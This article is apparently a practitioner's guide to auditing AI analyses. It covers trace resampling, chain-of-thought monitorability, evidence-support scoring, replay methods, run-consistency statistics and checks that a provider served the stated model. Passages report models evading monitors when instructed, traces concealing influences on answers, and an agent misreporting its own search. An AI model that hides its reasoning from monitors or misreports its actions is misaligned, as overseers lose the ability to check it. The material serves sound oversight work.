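Cutting a trace makes calculations look more important than they are. The answer jumps when the model writes down the result of a sum, although an earlier decision about what to add up may have made that result inevitable. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model continue from a chosen point instead of forcing an answer there. For each sentence, they do the following:

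1. They keep the trace up to and including the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. They keep the trace up to just before the sentence and let the model write something else there, again 100 times.
3. They discard runs from the second batch in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two batches.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as they move apart. If $p(a)$ is the share of answer $a$ with the sentence and $q(a)$ is its share without, then

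$$D = \sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

Suppose a chain contains the sentence "The 2021 filing is out of date, so I'll set it aside." With that sentence, the model concludes "probably" in 80% of runs and "possibly" in 20%. Without it, the shares are 30% and 70%, so $D = 0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$. For a sentence that only restates the question, the shares might be 80% and 20% with it and 78% and 22% without it, so $D$ is about 0.001. A reviewer who can question only one step should question the dismissal of the filing.

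Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier conclusion mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. If this holds for analytic work, a reviewer should look first at where the model decided what to investigate or changed its mind. This guidance is tentative because the main evidence comes from 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems.

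A single round of resampling can also make a decisive idea look unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often return to an idea after researchers remove it. The model might replace the sentence about the filing, then set the filing aside two paragraphs later. The final answers would barely change, and $D$ would be close to zero. The paper therefore proposes a stricter measure that counts only runs in which the idea never reappears.

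Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, testing every sentence of one such trace takes 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the trace. A reviewer would realistically test only a few sentences that look important, and would need a model that accepts a partly written trace.

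### Tasks too hard to do without a trace

A common reply to the hint experiments is that they use questions the model could answer without writing anything down. If a task is too hard for that, the necessary steps have to appear in the trace, where a reader can find them. Young attributes a related argument to Baker and colleagues, who hold that a trace can be very informative for monitoring even if it doesn't match the model's internal computation.

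Lanham and colleagues' results partly agree. The model gained most from reasoning on algebra, where interfering with the trace also changed the most answers. But on the logic questions, reasoning added only one percentage point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on the trace more than those for any other task except algebra. So the accuracy gained from a trace is an unreliable guide to how much the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks. This fits the reply but is a problem for auditors, since a stronger model has less need to write its steps down.

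OpenAI has since published measurements of monitorability on a far stronger model. Monitorability is whether a monitor, usually a second model, can infer particular facts about a model's behaviour from its trace. For example, the monitor might have to determine whether a planted hint affected the answer, which theorem the model used in a proof, or whether the model exploited a flaw in a task's scoring. The score is high only if the monitor identifies the cases where the behaviour occurred without also flagging cases where it didn't.

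OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. For both models, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and scores generally rose with trace length. When OpenAI compared long Astra traces with Sol traces of the same length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments. These results support the reply, as does the finding that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to but showed no sign of concealing the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text.

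In two other environments, the gap persisted at longer lengths. One of them, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", has the same structure as the analyst's remark about a front. Material that OpenAI added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of it. Oddly, Astra's final answers here cited the added material more often than Sol's did, so a reviewer should check both the answer and the trace for signs of influence.

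The reply therefore holds for only some parts of an analysis. Suppose the sanctioned person owns 60% of one company, which owns 70% of a second, which owns 80% of the shipping firm. A model may have to write out the multiplication to find that his interest is 33.6%, and the reviewer can check it. Deciding whether a brother-in-law's shares amount to control may need no written steps. The model could have settled on "probably" before the first token of the trace and then written a plausible argument for it. Analysts are most often asked for judgements like this, and OpenAI's results suggest that newer models will write less about them. The company says that Astra seems to have less "necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

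### Checking claims one at a time

Evidence support doesn't depend on any of this. A reviewer can check whether a filing says what the answer claims, whatever went on inside the model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, defines a simple score for it:

$$F = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{g(c,E) = \text{supported}\}.$$

Here $C$ is the set of checkable claims in the output, $E$ is the evidence kept from the session, and $g$ is the rule for deciding whether the evidence supports a claim. The score is the share of claims that pass. To compute it, the reviewer splits the output into separate claims, links each one to a passage or tool result, and uses $g$ to judge whether that evidence supports it.

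Suppose the answer about the shipping firm contains five checkable claims.

| Claim | What the record contains | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctioned person held 40% of the shares until 2021 | A 2021 filing that states this | Supported |
| His brother-in-law then bought them | A transfer notice naming both men | Supported |
| The brother-in-law can appoint two of the three directors | The firm's articles | Supported |
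| The sanctioned person still signs for the firm's bank account | A bank letter from 2019 | Not supported |
| No other shareholder owns more than 10% | A register result that breaks off after one page | Unresolved |

Three of the five claims have support, so $F = 0.60$. If the reviewer leaves out the unresolved claim, the score is three out of four, or 0.75. If the missing pages of the register later confirm the claim, the score is four out of five, or 0.80. An organisation with a pass mark of 0.70 would reject the answer if it counts the unresolved claim as unsupported and accept it if it leaves the claim out, and this convention may not be written down. Khatchadourian asks users of the score to specify how they treat unresolved claims, and to report missing evidence as missing instead of counting it as perfect support. Reporting all three counts (three supported, one unsupported, one unresolved)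 is better still.

The share also gives every claim equal weight. The outdated bank letter might be the only evidence that the sanctioned person himself still has any role, and without it the "probably" in the judgement is unsupported. A model could also raise the share to 0.80 by adding five correct but trivial claims, such as the firm's address and founding year. The reviewer should therefore mark the claims on which the judgement depends and report those separately.

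A reviewer can't tell whether a source supports a claim by matching words alone. Khatchadourian gives the example of a claim that an account exceeded a limit. A source may contain the same account and numbers but show that the balance was below the limit. Similarly, "He held 40% until 2021" doesn't support "He holds 40%", although the wording is close. Conversely, a good paraphrase may share no wording with its source.

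The original output can make this work easy or nearly impossible. SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, points out that a bibliography at the end of an intelligence assessment doesn't tell the reader which source supports which judgement. It calls for a source for each claim, a stated basis for each level of confidence, and a mark that separates what the model retrieved from what it inferred. That mark matters for the shipping answer because "probably controls" is an inference, which no passage can support in the way that a filing supports a shareholding. The reviewer has to check the facts behind the inference and judge whether they justify it.

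Khatchadourian couldn't compute the score for his own experiments because his software had rewritten the logs for cases where repeated runs reached different decisions, leaving empty lists in place of the tool outputs.

### Automated checkers

A reviewer can quickly check five claims by hand, but a long report may contain hundreds, and the reviewer could use a model to check those. Khatchadourian warns that his formula is "a target, not a validated grader", and recommends calibrating any automatic checker against human judgements on the same task.

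Results from similar tasks suggest he is right to worry. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to decide whether traces mentioned a hint, which is simpler than deciding whether a filing supports a claim about control. The model agreed with their annotations 80% of the time. Suppose a support checker were also right 80% of the time, and 90 of the 100 claims in a report had support. It would pass 72 of the supported claims and 2 of the 10 unsupported ones, giving the report a score of 0.74 instead of 0.90. It would also flag 26 claims, only 8 of which would be unsupported. The checker could still save a reviewer time, provided a person examines the flagged claims and a sample of those that passed, but it would be a poor basis for certifying a report.

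The citations that AI research tools attach to their answers save the reviewer the work of finding each passage, but someone still has to read it to check that it supports the claim. A checker also looks only at claims that the answer makes. If a search for a misspelled surname found nothing and the answer never mentions the search, the checker can pass every claim and miss the most important gap in the analysis.

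### What people notice when they read a trace

Human reviewers miss omissions too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one case, consisting of a picture, a short scenario, a model's moral verdict and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some reasoning traces intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the others. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

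| Trace | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

When there was no error, 15.5% still reported one, so the omissions raised the figure by only about 24 percentage points. Models given the same task also caught omissions much less reliably than other errors. Yet omissions were the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models.

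Confident wording, such as "clearly" and "without doubt", reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by nearly 40%, but had no measurable effect on their stated trust. Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), and people who trusted the system were less likely to have reported an error. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement with a verdict makes people less critical of the reasoning. Finding an error may also have lowered trust, since participants looked for errors first. Moral judgements about pictures are quite different from analysis of company filings, but like much analytic work, they have no answer key.

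In a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. This is a good reason to put the source next to each claim, and not to edit a trace to make it read smoothly.

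The layout of the reasoning also affects how well reviewers find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 participants GPT-5 reasoning traces in six formats, with an error planted in some of the traces. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed traces and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct ones. When the model stated a plan before carrying it out, they identified the faulty step in only 57.1% of the flawed traces and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct ones. Yet the planned format was the most popular, with 26% of the votes against 22% for plain steps. An organisation that chooses its audit format by reviewer preference could easily choose one that makes errors harder to find.

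The exact percentages are not very reliable, because each format received only about 50 judgements in the error task, split between correct and flawed traces, and some formats' flawed traces came from a set of questions that other formats didn't use. The participants' task was also easier than the June reviewer's, because their traces averaged about four steps.

Real traces are long and often hard to follow. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces! (2025)* describes studies by Bhambri and colleagues in which people rated several kinds of trace. The long, meandering ones from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training another model, but people rated them lowest for interpretability and predictability. A reviewer who reads the shipping trace from the start may be tired, and half persuaded, by the time the model sets aside the 2021 filing. It would be safer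 to read the filings and the nine tool calls first, write down what they establish about control, and then read how the model reached "probably".

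## Running the analysis again and comparing the results

After reading the record, the reviewer can run the analysis again in two ways. In a live rerun, the model searches the company register and other sources as they stand on 10 June. In a frozen replay, the model still generates all new text, but software answers each tool call with the result recorded on 3 March.

### What each kind of rerun tests

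A live rerun tests whether the judgement still holds, but it is a weak test of the March work because a different answer may only reflect new filings. A frozen replay rules out that explanation by holding the evidence fixed. Khatchadourian makes this distinction in his framework for rerunning financial agents, and adds that the experimenter must reset anything the tools can change, such as a case file where the model saves notes.

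The two kinds of rerun are most useful together. If frozen replays mostly give "probably" and live reruns mostly give "unlikely", the sources or tools have probably changed since March. If frozen replays also give "unlikely", either the March answer was an unusual draw, or the model or its settings have changed.

Live reruns can differ greatly from the original run. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) recorded two open-weight models working on 80 hardware-design and computer-security tasks, then repeated each task both as a replay and as a live rerun. The tools called at each turn overlapped with the recording by 0.87 to 0.90 in the replays, but by only 0.20 to 0.30 in the live reruns. At the 95th percentile, live reruns used up to 4.98 times as many input tokens as the original, while replays used at most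 1.18 times as many.

An auditor should not copy this replay method, because in an audit the model has to be free to choose differently. Gretz and colleagues wanted a repeatable workload for testing servers, so their software often forced the model to call the recorded tool to make the recorded result fit. Much of the agreement therefore came from the software.

### When the model asks for something new

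A model with that freedom will eventually make a request that isn't in the record. In March, the model misspelled the owner's surname in its fifth search and found nothing. If it spells the name correctly in a replay, the software has no recorded result to return.

Returning an empty result for a search that the original run didn't make would be the worst choice, because the model might conclude that the owner has no other holdings. Matching calls by position can have the same effect. Chronicle, a testing tool (Chawla and Koul, 2026), gives the fifth call to a tool the fifth recorded result and reports an error if the number of calls differs. That check would not detect a new spelling, so the model could receive "no matches" for a name that nobody had searched.

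It is safer to compare each request with the record and stop if they differ. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recorder that does this by default. It ends the replay and logs the divergence if a call has no recorded response, a tool call doesn't match the record, or a recorded response goes unused. A permissive setting lets the run continue and logs every divergence, but some requests to the model may then go to the real provider.

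Stopping also introduces a bias. The replays that finish are the ones that followed the March path, so they will tend to reach the March answer more often than the model otherwise would. The reviewer should count the stopped replays and read the request that stopped each one.

### Reconstruction from the log

Some systems offer a "replay" that never calls the model. *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026) describes a system for scientific work that goes through the log in order and reuses each saved output. In the paper's main example, a language model planned five steps to train and evaluate a classifier on breast-cancer data, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.9877. The replay returned the same figure without rerunning any of the steps.

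This is reconstruction, which shows that the log is complete enough to rebuild the session but gives no evidence that the model would plan the same five steps again. Sureshkumar counts a run as reproducible if a replay gives identical outputs without re-executing anything. By that measure, his comparison system, which kept no log, scored zero even though it reached the same accuracy.

A reviewer can use reconstruction to step through the March session as it happened, but should not call it a rerun, because replaying any intact log gives the same answer every time. Chawla and Koul report this kind of result (20 repetitions, no differences, no model calls) and rightly present it as a check on their software, not on a model.

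Reconstruction also can't test whether a correction works. In one of Chawla and Koul's six test cases, a trading agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer asked for a trade of about $1,000. If every step comes from the log, the bad sale reappears even after a programmer fixes the trading tool. Chronicle can instead take the first model call from the log and run the tool and everything after it live. In all six cases, tests run this way failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests themselves and used simulated models, so these results demonstrate the method but don't measure its success rate.

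The same approach suits the misspelled surname. The reviewer can keep the first four calls from the record, correct the fifth and let the model continue from there. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses a similar method, which it calls selective replay, to debug groups of cooperating models. If the reviewer does this several times and the usual answer changes, the misspelling affected the result.

### Execution lineage

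Analysts often need to update an analysis rather than test it. Suppose the shipping firm corrects its shareholder list in May. Rerunning the whole analysis would also regenerate the parts unrelated to shareholders, and some of them would change by chance.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose an alternative called execution lineage, which reruns only the steps that a change affects. Each step produces a saved document and declares which earlier documents it uses. The software then computes an identifier for step $v$:

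$$k_v = h(\sigma_v,\ x_v,\ \{k_u : u \in \mathrm{pred}(v)\}).$$

Here $\sigma_v$ is the specification of the step, $x_v$ is a hash of its inputs, and the $k_u$ are the identifiers of the steps it directly depends on. The function $h$ combines them into one value.

Suppose the analysis consists of notes on shareholders, notes on directors, notes on press reports, and an answer based on the first two. The corrected list changes the shareholder notes' identifier, which changes the answer's identifier, so the software reruns both. The other two sets of notes keep their identifiers, and the software reuses them word for word.

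Rosen and Rosen tested this on a memo about whether a health system should expand its video and phone appointments. They compared it with two simpler methods. In both, GPT-5.2 rewrote the memo from the old version and the current sources, and in one they also told the model what had changed. They ran each method three times per task.

In the first task, the change concerned staff recruitment and should not have affected the memo. Execution lineage left the memo identical in all three runs and used 382 input tokens, compared with about 11,700 for the other methods. Those methods rewrote the memo every time, adding recruitment material in two of three runs, and in all three when the model's input identified the change.

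In the second task, a new budget rule should have changed the memo, and it did under every method. Execution lineage also kept the memo consistent with the supporting documents, scoring 1.00 against 0.50 for the others. It took 74 seconds, about twice as long as the other methods. Rosen and Rosen say that only their method fully preserved the documents that should have stayed the same, but they report no preservation figures for the other two.

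The experiment is small, and the main result in the first task follows almost directly from the design, since software that doesn't rerun a step can't change its output. An unchanged paragraph in the June version therefore doesn't give an auditor a second confirmation of the March finding. The method also depends on a correct list of dependencies. If the notes on directors relied on the shareholder list and nobody declared that dependency, an outdated conclusion would survive the update.

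### Five levels of comparison

After a rerun, the reviewer has to decide what should match. Khatchadourian's framework distinguishes five levels, here with examples from the shipping case.

| What the reviewer compares | A difference it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Decision | One run ends in "probably" and another in "possibly" |
| Set of tools | One run never consults the press archive |
| Order of tools, including repeats | One run searches the register again after reading the press reports |
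| Tools and arguments | Two runs make the same search with different spellings |
| Tools, arguments and results | The same search returns a new shareholder list |

The last four levels build on one another. For example, two runs that use the same tools in the same order must also use the same set of tools. The decision is separate from them, because following the same path is neither necessary nor sufficient for two runs to reach the same answer.

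Before checking for an exact match, software can standardise the order of the fields in each request, because the order usually makes no difference, unlike a changed account number. The software must also distinguish a run that used no tools from one whose log is missing.

Two runs can match at every level even if the model had different reasons for what it did. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of two runs that make the same check on a failed database, one as part of a routine sweep and the other because of a code in the error message.

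Khatchadourian's first study measures agreement by unanimity, the share of cases in which every run matches:

$$U_\phi = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\{\phi(R_{q1}) = \dots = \phi(R_{qk_q})\}.$$

$Q$ is the set of cases, $R_{qi}$ is the record of run $i$ on case $q$, and $k_q$ is the number of runs on case $q$. The function $\phi$ keeps only the part under comparison, such as the tool names in order. When $\phi$ keeps only the decision, $U_\phi$ is the decision agreement. A value of 84% means all runs reached the same decision in 84% of the cases, not that 84% of runs matched some reference.

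### Same decision, different path

Khatchadourian applied this measure to 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks with 50 cases each. In the compliance task, the model examined a suspicious transaction and decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In the data task, it examined a faulty record and decided whether to fix, escalate or quarantine it. The study covers 12 configurations, each pairing one model with one task. Models on local machines ran each case eight times, and commercial services ran each case three times.

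| Configuration | Cases | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data | 50 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data | 25 | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 50 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 50 | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 50 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the data cases but used its tools in the same order on only 26%. On the compliance cases, it always used the same set of tools and varied only their order or how many times it used them. GPT-OSS was more consistent in its tool use than in its decisions. In three cases, it used the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions.

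One of the data cases was a trade with a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 handled it three times, and the software recorded "quarantine" each time. In the first run, the model looked up the error details, checked earlier fixes twice, consulted reference data and called a tool that refers the case to a human. In the other two, it checked earlier fixes three times and never called that tool. A bank that compared only the decisions would see perfect agreement and miss that the model had asked for human help in only one run.

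Any of the three recorded decisions may have come from the software rather than the model. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in a default label, which for the data task was "quarantine". The logs don't record when this happened. In a follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian reports that Claude Sonnet 4's most common recorded decision was "quarantine" in 49 of the 50 data cases, although the intended answers were much more varied. A system that gives nearly every case the same label will score well on agreement even if it is poor at telling cases apart.

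The first study has other weaknesses. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and its logs do not consistently include the arguments and results of tool calls, so it couldn't have detected a misspelled search.

### Tests on 2026 models

For the follow-up, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same 100 cases in July 2026. This time he recorded the arguments and results, and the software no longer filled in missing decisions. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same request, so changes in the sources can't explain any differences. Of the 600 runs, 570 belonged to cases with three usable records.

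He also changed the measure to the share of runs in each case that gave the most common result, so two matching runs out of three score 67% instead of zero.

| Model | Decision | Order of tools | Order, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

These figures look better than the earlier 84% mainly because the measure changed. With three runs per case, an average of 94% or 95% means that between 83% and 93% of cases were unanimous. When Khatchadourian applied the new measure to his old records of Claude Sonnet 4, its decisions scored 94.3%, almost the same as those of Claude Sonnet 5. The two tests used different settings, but they provide no evidence that the newer model repeats its decisions more reliably.

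Even when all three decisions agreed, the full paths differed about two-thirds of the time. In one such case, the data lacked a standard code for a security. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in each run and always decided to escalate. But in one run it searched past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two the search returned a summary of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Comparing only decisions or tool names would have missed this difference, which is the closest published parallel to the misspelled surname.

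Exact comparison can also exaggerate the differences between runs. In the same case, the model worded its reason for escalating differently each time, and the comparison counted each wording as a new path. A reviewer should therefore compare search terms and account numbers separately from free text.

Researchers don't yet know which differences between runs usually matter. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that, in Yagubyan's study of repeated tool use, models that used tools in a more consistent order tended to be right more often, but consistency in the arguments passed to the tools had no significant link to correctness. This finding is about averages, and one wrong argument can still ruin a particular analysis.

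### When the records share a fault

Comparing runs can be misleading if their logs are incomplete. Khatchadourian showed this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 runs on small accounting tasks. The agreement score stayed at 100% whether he removed only the first call from each record or every call, because each set of records had lost the same calls. A check for required tools detected half of the damaged records, while a comparison with a second log, which the software wrote as each tool finished, detected all of them.

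A second log is especially useful if the model writes the first one. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. They record tool calls with separate software that the agent cannot alter, then compare this record with the agent's account after each session.

### How many runs are enough

Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as the number of runs grows. Khatchadourian gives the example of a model that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that $k$ of them all agree is

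$$0.9^k + 0.1^k.$$

That comes to 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, even though the model is equally variable in both cases. The local models had eight runs and the commercial services had three, so their unanimity scores are not directly comparable.

A reviewer usually has the reverse problem. Every run has agreed with the March answer, and they want to know how often the model might still disagree. If the true rate of disagreement is $d$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-d)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

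$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all in agreement | Disagreement rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Three matching runs are therefore very weak evidence of stability, and even after 20, the model could still give a different answer one time in seven. If the March documents come to 160,000 tokens, 59 runs would process at least 9.4 million tokens, so few reviewers will do that many for a routine question.

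The formula assumes independent runs under the same conditions, so each run needs a fresh seed and no access to notes from earlier runs. The result applies only to the question and evidence used in those runs.

The same system can look excellent or poor depending on how a team summarises repeated runs. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three runs is right is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99%, but the chance that all three are right is $0.8^3$, or 51%. *Skill Roulette* cites CAR-bench, where leading models succeeded in all three attempts less than half the time on the hardest kind of task, though they succeeded in at least one attempt more often. An analyst who files a single answer needs to know how often a single run is right.

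### Stable errors and useful disagreement

Khatchadourian also found runs that agreed on a wrong answer. In his accounting tasks, a small model called Granite had to escalate any discrepancy of 1,000 cents or more. In all three runs, it chose "investigate" instead for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents.

He found the same problem on a larger scale when he tested two automated judges that decided whether a banking assistant could carry out an action. He wrote 108 situations in which explicit rules determined the right ruling, and asked for each ruling three times.

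| Judge | Share of runs giving the most common ruling | Rulings that matched the rules | Situations with the same wrong ruling three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.1% | 82.6% | 9 of 101 |
| Jev, a commercial classifier | 98.7% | 54.5% | 46 of 105 |

A bank that chose Jev for its repeatability would have chosen the less accurate judge. Some of Jev's errors would have done little harm, because they confused "block" with "send for review", and both rulings stop the action. But Jev also approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked necessary evidence, while the other judge approved 6 of 107.

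But disagreement between runs can reveal a choice that can't be seen in a single answer, as it did with the data-preparation choices in Cui and Alexander's experiment. A reviewer who gets mixed answers should group the runs by answer and look for what each group has in common.

### Reporting a split in the shipping case

Suppose the reviewer makes 20 frozen replays of the shipping analysis with the model version the analyst used. Eleven end in "probably", four in "possibly" and one in "unlikely". The other four stop because the model searches for a spelling of the owner's surname that isn't on record.

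Of the 16 replays that finished, 11 (69%) agree with the March answer. The four that stopped might have agreed or disagreed, so the share for all 20 lies between 55% (11 of 20) and 75% (15 of 20). Khatchadourian treats unknown outcomes in his banking experiments the same way, counting them first as failures and then as successes. With only 16 finished replays, a standard 95% interval for the long-run share of finished replays that answer "probably" is also wide, from 44% to 86%.

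The reviewer then reads the replays. In ten of the eleven that ended in "probably", the model treated the power to appoint directors as control. In four of the other five, it required a majority of the shares. Most of the split therefore comes from the question not defining "control", and more replays would only measure the split more precisely. The analyst's office has to decide what the word means. The four stopped replays point to a separate problem, because the model tried the correct spelling of the surname in all of them but never did in the March session.

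The reviewer's report could put it like this:

We repeated the 3 March analysis 20 times using the evidence recorded that day. Eleven runs ended in "probably", four in "possibly" and one in "unlikely". The other four could not finish because they needed a register search that was misspelled in the original analysis. Most of the disagreement came from two different meanings of "control". The judgement should not stand until the office has chosen a definition and someone has repeated the search with the correct spelling.

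If the aim is still to assess the original work, the reviewer should repeat the search using only filings that the register held on 3 March. They can then add the result to the record, state the definition in the question and make a new set of replays. A live rerun would also include later filings, so its results belong in a separate paragraph of the report.

The report gives counts because a reader of an intelligence or credit assessment would probably take "69%" as the chance that the sanctioned person controls the firm. The figure is only the share of finished replays in which the model chose the word "probably".

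## Showing that a recorded output came from the stated model

The reviewer's 20 replays are evidence about the March analysis only if the same model produced both. The analyst's software copied the model name in the manifest from the provider's reply. The provider may have served an older version, a compressed copy that costs less to run, or a faulty build like those that Anthropic ran by accident in 2025. Somebody may also have edited the log since the analysis.

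Some sellers appear to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed significantly from the official models' on two benchmarks. Other shortcuts are harder to notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a system for proving what a service ran, lists skipping layers, dropping early turns of a conversation, using less reasoning effort than advertised, and reusing stored answers to similar earlier questions.

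### Why rerunning the model doesn't settle it

One test is to run the stated model on the recorded prompt and compare the text. A mismatch doesn't prove that a different model was used, because rounding differences in the computation can change the output between runs of the same model. A matching judgement isn't proof either, since many models might answer "probably".

An exact comparison would work if the provider and the reviewer used the same batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware. But Karvonen and colleagues expect most checks to be statistical, because providers use different GPUs and their own software.

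### How Token-DiFR works

In Token-DiFR, a method from November 2025, the checker scores each of the provider's tokens given the provider's own earlier tokens, rather than generating a new text. One early difference therefore doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

1. The provider and the checker agree on the weights, number format, temperature, other sampling settings and random seed.
2. The provider generates the text as usual.
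3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores at every position, and is faster than generating the text.
4. From the seed, the checker recomputes the noise that the Gumbel-Max method added at each position, and finds the token with the highest total.
5. The checker measures how far the provider's token falls short of that total.
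6. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

For the provider's token $c$, the gap is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_c + T g_c),$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature. If the provider's token has the highest total, the gap is zero. If the sampling settings would have excluded that token, the gap is infinite, so the checker caps large gaps at a fixed maximum.

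In the earlier three-word example, the totals at $T=1$ were 2.09 for "probably" and 2.50 for "possibly", so the expected word is "possibly". The gap is 0 if the record contains "possibly" and 0.41 if it contains "probably".

A single gap of 0.41 proves little, because a 6,000-token trace from an honest run might contain several. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, at most about 1 token in 1,000 had a gap that large, compared with at least 1 in 100 when the provider's copy stored its weights in 4 bits. Averaging over many tokens makes that difference visible.

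### What Token-DiFR can detect

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered setup scores higher than an honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with honest runs from two types of GPU.

| Change from the agreed setup | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
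|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Saved attention results stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The exact AUC for detecting 4-bit weights at 300 tokens is above 0.999, so the shipping trace would be long enough to reveal this compression but too short to reveal the temperature change. Even with 10,000 tokens, a checker who allowed only 1% false alarms would have done no better than chance at detecting the temperature change, because GPUs running the model as stated already differed by about as much. When the provider and the checker used the same setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

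Karvonen and colleagues also report that over 98% of tokens match between honest parties, though their detailed results for this model include lower figures of 97% on a different GPU type and 95% with different serving software. Match rates can also be high when the model or seed is wrong, because the next token is often almost certain. The 4-bit copies still matched on 92% to 93% of tokens, and runs with the wrong seed matched on 76% to 85%, so the size of the gaps matters more than the number of matches.

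Small edits are much harder to detect. If someone changed the last word of the record from "possibly" to "probably", the gap of 0.41 would raise the average over 6,000 tokens by less than 0.0001. The hash chain is the better defence against such edits.

### Testing public hosts

At temperature zero the checker doesn't need a seed, so anyone with an open model's weights can test a company that hosts it. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is evidence that a host's setup differs from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause or prove that the answers are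 worse.

A dishonest host could also serve the real model only at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the checker needs the seed and the host's exact sampling procedure. Without a seed, the checker can measure how improbable the tokens are on average under the trusted model. For changes such as quantisation, this takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens as checking with the seed, and a host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of its compressed model.

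### Other kinds of evidence

| Method | What a pass supports | What the checker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The agreed model, settings and seed lead to almost exactly this text | Weights, full prompt, seed | One pass over the text |
| Activation fingerprints | The agreed model processed this text | Weights, full prompt, fingerprints from the provider | One pass, plus a few bytes per token |
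| Black-box test | The service behaves like a reference during the test | New answers from both | Many queries |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with a published fingerprint yields this output | The fingerprint and the proof | Roughly 10 to 1,000 times the normal computation |
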